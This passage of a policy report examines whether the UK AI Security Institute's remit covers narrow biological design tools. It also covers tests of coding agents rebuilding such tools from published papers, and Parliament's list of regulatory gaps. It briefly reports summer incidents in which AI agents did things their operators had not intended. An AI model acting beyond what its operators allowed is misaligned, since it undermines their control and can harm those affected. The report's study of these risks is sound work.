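An average attempt cost between $13 and $31. The scores overstate the agents' success somewhat, since each covers one function of a tool and the agents could optimise for it. Some agents may also have memorised published code during training. Even so, Muthupandiyan and colleagues concluded that developers who keep a tool's code private may need to be more careful about what else they publish. They also tried to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused, so a general model's safeguards can sometimes prevent people from using it to build narrow tools.

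The institute has therefore tested specialised models, but the published work covers safeguards and whether agents can copy tools. It has not published an assessment of how dangerous any particular biological tool is, which a remit based on "high potential for harm" would seem to require.

### The scientific report

Countries at the summit also agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it, with the institute providing the secretariat. The summit chair's statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), gave the review a "narrowly defined scope", the latest research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI models. It did not mention narrow AI. The previous day's declaration had allowed frontier AI to include some narrow systems, but Bengio's team took general-purpose AI as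 its subject, and the November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has the same focus. The 2026 edition covers the misuse potential and safeguards of specialised biological tools, and counts some of these models as general-purpose AI. The summit's clause would instead have included them because they might be dangerous despite being narrow.

### The position in late 2026

The institute seems to have kept the same remit when it changed its name. AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", and DSIT's 2023 definition of advanced AI included hazardous narrow systems.

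Ministers and MPs now mostly discuss frontier AI. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement of 7 September by the minister for AI, described models that can work for hours or days with little human involvement, and several incidents over the summer in which agents did things their operators had not intended. The institute had reported one of them. These are problems of general agents, and they have understandably taken priority over protein-design tools.

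The government has not settled how far its AI rules should go or which risks they should address. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported on 8 October that it was struggling to agree on both. Four days later, the government announced a package of measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The package includes small changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

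The UK still seems to have no law defining which narrow systems are dangerous enough to need special rules. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to demand access to models. They contrast frontier AI, which has many uses, with conventional tools that "solely perform a specific task". This is almost the opposite of the declaration's definition, which put some single-task systems at the frontier.

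The difference could matter if Parliament acts on the report. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps. Openly released biological tools illustrate this problem, but a law limited to frontier AI as the committee describes it would exclude most of them.

Another possibility is to regulate these tools separately. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on the UK's approach to AI regulation, describes the option of identifying the riskiest biological design tools, requiring risk assessments, and giving unlimited access only to researchers with relevant expertise. It also suggests preparing society for a world in which many people have such tools. The institute's own results make the second suggestion look more important, because restricting access to a tool achieves less if a coding agent can rebuild it from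 a published paper. The agents failed to rebuild the most complex of the three tools, though, so restrictions could still delay access to tools like that.
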